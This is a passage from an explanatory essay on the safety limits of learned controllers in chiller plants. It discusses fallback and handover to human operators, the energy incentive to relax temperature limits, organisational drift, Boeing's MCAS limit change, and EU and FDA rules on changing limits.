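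The rules need testing after changes to the plant. During the trials, engineers several times altered the software that turned the learned controller's decisions into commands for the machines, and each change could have affected the switch back to the rules. Alternating days between the learned controller and the rules would have exposed a problem quickly, but a permanent installation has no such test built in.

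Luo and colleagues list the reasons for withdrawal but don't count how often each occurred. They mention a pause in one trial in August without giving the reason. Gamble and Gao give no count for Google's data centres. The nearest figures come from simulation. On the runway task, Scarbro and Mangal's worst-case shield got stuck in 21.5% of 20-step runs. A chiller controller that got stuck at that rate would hand over about three times a day. A real plant should do far better, because thermometers are much more reliable than the camera in that test, but the example shows how a strict shield can make the fallback the normal way of running.

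A useful record would give the number of withdrawals per thousand hours and, for each one, the trigger, the state of the plant and the recovery time. The count alone could mislead, because wide tolerances also keep it low.

### When control returns to people

Air France Flight 447 shows how badly a handover can go. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on the Airbus A330. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a simpler mode without the usual protection against stalling. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. As on the Qantas flight, no part of the control system was learned.

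The French investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its final report (2012) that the false speed readings lasted less than a minute. The crew never identified the stall. The BEA also found that the pilots had received no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there.

A limit can fail in two ways when its sensors do. On Qantas 72, the computers kept enforcing the limit on false data and threw people against the ceiling, while on Air France 447 they stopped enforcing it because the data had become unreliable, just when the crew most needed it. No single rule for suspect readings would have been right in both cases. Designers can reduce the problem by keeping some limits that don't depend on the suspect sensor. For instance, if a chiller plant's temperature readings become suspect, its controller can still enforce minimum flow and the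 two-hour gap between switching a chiller on and off.

People lose some of the skills needed for manual control more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft handling were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

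If the same holds for plant operators, they will remember how to start a pump but find it harder to judge which pump to start or whether to trust the thermometer reading. Pilots fly part of most flights by hand and take regular simulator tests, while most building operators have no simulator. Operators' skills could fade faster than the pilots' did, although a study of 16 pilots in a simulator is weak evidence about plant operators.

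Operators usually have more time than a flight crew. If the water warms by 0.5°F a minute, it goes from 42°F to the 45°F limit in six minutes. That is long enough to switch to the old rules, but hardly long enough to work out why the learned controller's output had been 47°F. Mistakes also cost more in some plants than in others. Zhang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which nearly 20% of high-impact data-centre outages cost more than $1 million.

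If operators only switch the controller off and watch the rules take over, the drill would test the part of the job that pilots kept. A more useful drill would also include a false reading, such as a master sensor that has drifted 2°F low, to see whether anyone notices before the water gets too warm.

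## Who moves the limits once the controller is running?

A facility manager who chose a 45°F limit in March can raise it to 46°F in June by editing one number. The plant then loses some protection, even though every sensor works and the program enforces the new limit perfectly. A learned controller makes that edit more tempting because it runs the plant at the limit, so anyone can calculate what the limit costs.

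### Why the best setting is the limit itself

Suppose a chiller plant's electricity use, in kilowatt-hours a day, depends on the chilled-water temperature T as follows:

E(T) = 4,000 + 10 × (50 − T)².

The numbers are invented, but the shape of the energy curve comes from the trade-off between chillers and pumps. Total energy use falls as the water warms to 50°F, because the chillers save more energy than the extra pumping uses, and rises above that. Under the old rules, the water stays at 42°F and the system uses 4,640 kWh a day. It would use 4,490 kWh at 43°F, 4,360 at 44°F and 4,250 at 45°F, so a learned controller with a 45°F limit would run at 45°F. The same happens whenever energy use is still falling at the limit. If energy use were lowest at 44°F, the controller would stay there and the limit would make no difference.

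The old rules kept the water three degrees below the 45°F limit, but nobody had written that margin down as a requirement. The controller saves 390 kWh a day by using up that margin, without breaking any limit. A manager who meant 45°F as the warmest the water should ever be now gets 45°F water every day.

The controller in the Trane trials kept a small margin equal to the spread of its ten predictions, which shrinks as the networks' predictions converge. If more data reduces the spread from 0.6°F to 0.2°F, the highest average prediction the controller accepts rises from 44.4°F to 44.8°F. Daily retraining can therefore bring the water closer to the limit without anyone changing the limit.

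### What one more degree is worth

The saving from relaxing a limit has a precise value. The controller minimises E(T) subject to T ≤ L, where L is the limit. The standard method combines the two in one expression,

E(T) + μ × (T − L),

and looks for the point where a small change in T makes no difference to it. There, E′(T) + μ = 0, where E′ is the slope of the energy curve, so μ = −E′(T). If the curve is still falling at the limit, the best temperature is L and the lowest possible energy use is E(L). Raising L by a small amount then lowers energy use by μ times that amount. The multiplier μ is therefore the saving gained per degree of relaxation. (Lagrangian training uses the same kind of multiplier, but attaches it to a budget for breaches.)

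In the example, μ = 20 × (50 − L). The table shows how it changes as the manager raises the limit.

| Limit | Electricity per day | Multiplier (kWh a day per °F) | Saving from the next full degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45°F | 4,250 kWh | 100 | 90 kWh |
| 46°F | 4,160 kWh | 80 | 70 kWh |
| 47°F | 4,090 kWh | 60 | 50 kWh |
| 48°F | 4,040 kWh | 40 | 30 kWh |
| 49°F | 4,010 kWh | 20 | 10 kWh |
| 50°F | 4,000 kWh | 0 | None |

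At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, raising the limit by one degree saves $9 a day, or about $3,300 a year. Once the manager has allowed that, a second degree saves another $7 a day. The incentive weakens with each step but disappears only at 50°F, where the limit no longer restricts anything. Any reason to stop at 46°F or 47°F has to come from something other than the energy savings.

Evidence for keeping the limit could come from the harm it prevents, but that is much harder to measure. Suppose the plant also cools a scanner in the building's clinic, and overheating it would cost $5 million in damage and lost work. Raising the limit from 45°F to 46°F increases the yearly chance of this from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The expected loss rises by $5,000 a year, which is more than the saving, so the change is a mistake. But in 998 years out of 1,000 the scanner is fine and the accounts show only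 the saving. A single plant would have to run for thousands of years before its records showed the difference in risk.

The multiplier can also help a careful manager. A program like the Trane controller could estimate it by comparing the best command under a 45°F limit with the best under 46°F. Many of the 83 limits in those trials would probably have had a multiplier of zero at any given moment, and the manager could keep those limits tight without worsening the controller's results. Someone will sooner or later ask to relax the few limits with high multipliers, so those most need a written reason for where they are set.

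### Plans to widen the range

When Google announced direct control in 2018, Gamble and Gao wrote that it would relax its limits by expanding the controller's narrow range "as the technology matures, for even greater reductions". They didn't say who would approve an expansion, what would count as mature, or what would make Google narrow the range again.

Starting with narrow limits and widening them later is sensible, and engineers recommend it. Lazic and colleagues, who ran the learned controller on one of Google's server floors, kept fan speeds and valve positions within a range based on past operation while the program explored. Where there are no records of past operation, they advise starting with a conservative range and expanding it gradually. They also capped how much a fan or valve could change from one 30-second step to the next, since large changes can wear out the hardware.

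This advice concerns the range of commands during exploration. Widening that range is less risky than raising a temperature limit, because the sensors soon show whether the floor has become too warm, and the engineers can reverse the change. Raising the temperature limit removes the standard they would use to judge the result.

Lazic and colleagues aimed to run close to the upper bounds on temperature and pressure without exceeding them, using as little power and water as possible. Their results give some idea of how much money less cautious targets could save. The program cost 94% as much to run as the existing controllers when it used the same kind of temperature target, and 90.7% as much when it directly controlled the air temperature in front of the servers. They credit the potential saving of about 9% to coordinating all the cooling units and running at slightly higher values. They say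 they would need longer experiments for a precise figure, as the tests of the learned controller lasted about a day each.

(The 17.9% saving that a later survey gives for this study seems to come from a different measure. Lazic and colleagues' average cost falls from 142.2 to 116.7, which is 17.9%, but those are units of the program's own objective, and they note that it doesn't correspond exactly to dollars.)

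Neither Google account specifies when to stop widening the limits. The Trane engineers had a partial answer, since they relaxed several limits after finding that the old rules had already done what those limits forbade. An owner has no such precedent for going beyond what the old rules did.

### How organisations drift

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains why many small and reasonable changes can add up to a dangerous one. In his account, three boundaries surround the people doing a job: the points at which the business fails financially, the work becomes too much for them, and the work stops being safe. Managers demand efficiency to stay away from the first boundary, and workers find easier ways to do things to stay away from the second. Both pressures push the work towards the third boundary, and everyday variation in how people work is enough to take it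 there.

Several layers of protection can hide this movement, because when one weakens, the others still work. Rasmussen concludes that such defences are likely to decay over time when pressure to cut costs dominates. His main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had added equipment, allowed too many passengers, put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to a harbour that required a different docking procedure. Each was trying to do their own job efficiently, and none could see how the decisions combined.

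The chiller plant can show the same pattern. Suppose the clinic's scanner is damaged if its cooling water goes above 52°F. When a chiller fails, the water warms by 0.5°F a minute until the standby chiller takes over, which normally takes ten minutes. The facility manager raises the limit to 46.5°F to save energy. Separately, the maintenance team accepts a slower, 13-minute start so it can put off a repair.

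| Change | Water at the moment of failure | Time until the standby takes over | Hottest water (damage above 52°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45°F | 10 minutes | 50°F |
| Higher limit only | 46.5°F | 10 minutes | 51.5°F |
| Slower standby only | 45°F | 13 minutes | 51.5°F |
| Both | 46.5°F | 13 minutes | 53°F |

Each change is safe on its own. The manager can check the first against the standby's normal starting time, and the maintenance team can check the second against the old limit. Neither change affects ordinary operation, because the standby rarely has to start quickly. Under the old rules, with the water at 42°F, the same two changes would have led to 48.5°F at worst, and the unwritten three-degree margin would have covered both.

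Rasmussen's evidence comes mainly from accidents. He cites court reports on several disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, as showing that organisations had drifted steadily towards an accident under pressure to cut costs. This method can't show how many organisations drifted without an accident, or how many resisted the pressure. A later simulation study, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the behaviour he described, which shows that his explanation is coherent but not how common the behaviour is.

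Rasmussen's preferred remedy partly supports learned controllers with hard limits. He doubts that wider margins help for long, because people adapt to them and use them up. He also thinks safety campaigns work only as long as someone keeps up the pressure. He recommends making the boundaries of safe operation explicit and visible to the people who work near them, and giving those people a chance to learn how to cope there. He adds that working close to a known boundary may be safer than keeping an excessive margin that will erode unpredictably.

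A list of hard limits makes some boundaries explicit. In the example, though, the setting is 45°F and damage starts at 52°F. A manager who sees only the first number doesn't know how much margin is left, or that the margin depends on a standby chiller that another team looks after. To make that clear, the list would need to show both temperatures and the assumptions that connect them.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

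Investigators have documented in detail how Boeing raised a limit in the 737 MAX's flight software late in the aircraft's development. The limit set how far the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, prepared by its majority staff and published in September 2020, gives the fullest account of how Boeing changed the limits on MCAS. In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds and in conditions that airline flights don't normally meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing redesigned MCAS to act at lower speeds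 too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

Besides cost, Boeing had a safety reason for the change, since pilots need an aircraft that behaves predictably near a stall. Cost mattered more in how Boeing described the function. In 2013, its employees had decided to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "greater certification and training impact".

Leaders of the 737 MAX programme approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. Later that morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual and training material. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The committee couldn't determine whether the pilot knew about it.

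Several checks could have caught the change:

- Boeing's certification plans set out how it would show that the aircraft met the rules. A panel of international aviation authorities, which the committee quotes, found that Boeing hadn't updated these plans to describe the expanded function.
- The FAA had at first kept for itself the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It handed both to Boeing, in December 2016 and January 2017, shortly before it certified the aircraft in March. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91 certification plans to the company.
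- The FAA writes issue papers to work through unusual design questions, and the 737 MAX had 88 of them, but none was specifically about MCAS. The international panel believed that staff who fully understood the function would probably have asked for one. It would then probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the expanded range many times and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned the expanded range. After the first crash, the FAA drafted a review that found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no breach of the rules. If the draft was right, a manufacturer could quadruple a safety-relevant limit without a new review and still comply.

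Two aircraft crashed, killing 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019. In both, MCAS acted on false data from a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The larger limit was one of several causes. The pilots' manuals didn't describe MCAS, and it could act repeatedly, as it did more than 20 times on the first of the two flights. An earlier version that Boeing built for a US Air Force tanker used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the stick.

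A limit on the size of each movement doesn't limit the total movement. The hotel valve controller described earlier has a similar check, which lets a valve move at most ten percentage points in five minutes. A valve that starts 40% open can be fully open after half an hour.

The case also shows that checking that the program enforces a new limit is not enough, because other safety decisions depend on the old one. Relying on a single sensor is less risky when a false reading can move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. In the chiller plant, a 13-minute standby is acceptable with a 45°F limit but not with 46.5°F. Whoever changes a limit has to find the decisions that relied on the old value and recheck them.

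### What the rules say about changing a limit

Three sets of rules come closest to covering changes to a learned controller's limits. The first is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It covers machines with moving parts, which could include a chiller, and it addresses machines that keep learning, which it describes as having "self-evolving behaviour".

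Under the regulation, the manufacturer must set the limits of a machine's safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine, including any self-tuning controller, nor its operators may change the settings or rules if the change could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

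The machine must also identify its installed safety software and collect evidence of any change to that software or its configuration. Its logs must show for five years which versions of the safety software were uploaded. For self-evolving machines, data on safety-related decisions must stay available for a year. But the log and the decision data are kept only to show compliance when a national authority asks for them, and these provisions give a tenant or a worker beside the machine no right to see them.

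Whether a machine needs outside review depends on what its learned part does. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of machinery that an independent body must assess. Two cover machine-learning systems that perform a safety function. A learned shield would probably fall into one of these two categories, but a learned controller behind a fixed safety check might not, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep the controller and the safety check separate.

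A change after sale counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, and if it affects safety enough to require new protective measures. If a manufacturer plans from the start for a machine's limit to lie anywhere between 45 and 48, an owner who later moves it from 45 to 48 hasn't made a substantial modification. The regulation also doesn't cover limits unrelated to safety. A limit that keeps a chiller from freezing and bursting is probably covered, but one that keeps an office comfortable isn't.

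The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews planned changes more directly. The current version of its guidance for medical devices that contain AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025. Such a plan describes which changes the manufacturer will make to a device and how it will assess them, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes can still need one.

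For an insulin pump like the iLet, a plan might allow the maker to reduce the lowest glucose target by a stated amount if a trial of a stated size found no increase in severe lows. The FDA would judge both the change and the trial before either happened. But if the plan accepted a trial as small as the iLet's 13-week one, which had a handful of severe lows, the maker could change the limit on weak evidence. The guidance also describes the agency's current thinking and, as Knobbe Martens points out, is not legally binding.

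The third set of rules is the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, which entered into force on 27 July, had postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as safety components in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

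Article 14 covers the person who supervises the running system but has little about the person who edits its limits. Other parts of the Act do more to address such edits by requiring the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation up to date and build in automatic logs. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented before the first assessment don't require a new assessment.

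| Rules | Who approves a change of limit | What goes on record | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027 | The manufacturer, in its risk assessment; an independent body first, if machine learning performs the safety function | Safety software versions for five years; safety decisions of self-evolving machines for one year | Limits unrelated to safety; access for anyone but the authorities |
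| FDA change control plans, current guidance from August 2025 | The FDA approves the plan, and the manufacturer then makes the changes it covers | The plan and the manufacturer's test results | How far a plan may go and how much evidence it must demand |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider, within changes it documented in advance | Technical documentation and automatic logs | Who may edit a limit during use |

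All three sets of rules ask for less review when the manufacturer planned the change in advance. A few people again make the judgement early, which is what the sceptics object to. But this approach would have been an improvement for MCAS, because no approved plan provided for raising its limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees or specified what Boeing would have to show first.

The 45°F comfort limit in an office probably falls outside all three. It isn't a safety function or part of a medical device, and a controller that only saves energy is unlikely to count as high-risk. No regulator would have to approve a change to 46°F or be told about it, so any procedure for changing the limit has to come from the owner or the tenants' leases.

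An owner could borrow the FDA's approach and decide before the controller starts how far each limit may move and on what evidence. For the plant with the scanner, the plan might let the limit rise to 46°F at most, in half-degree steps, with approval from someone whose budget doesn't gain from the saving. With a ten-minute standby, the water would reach at most 51°F after a failure, one degree below the point of damage. If the standby slowed to 13 minutes, the water would reach 52.5°F, half a degree above that point. The plan would have to require returning the limit to 45°F whenever the standby takes longer than ten minutes to start, and the maintenance team would need to know about this rule.
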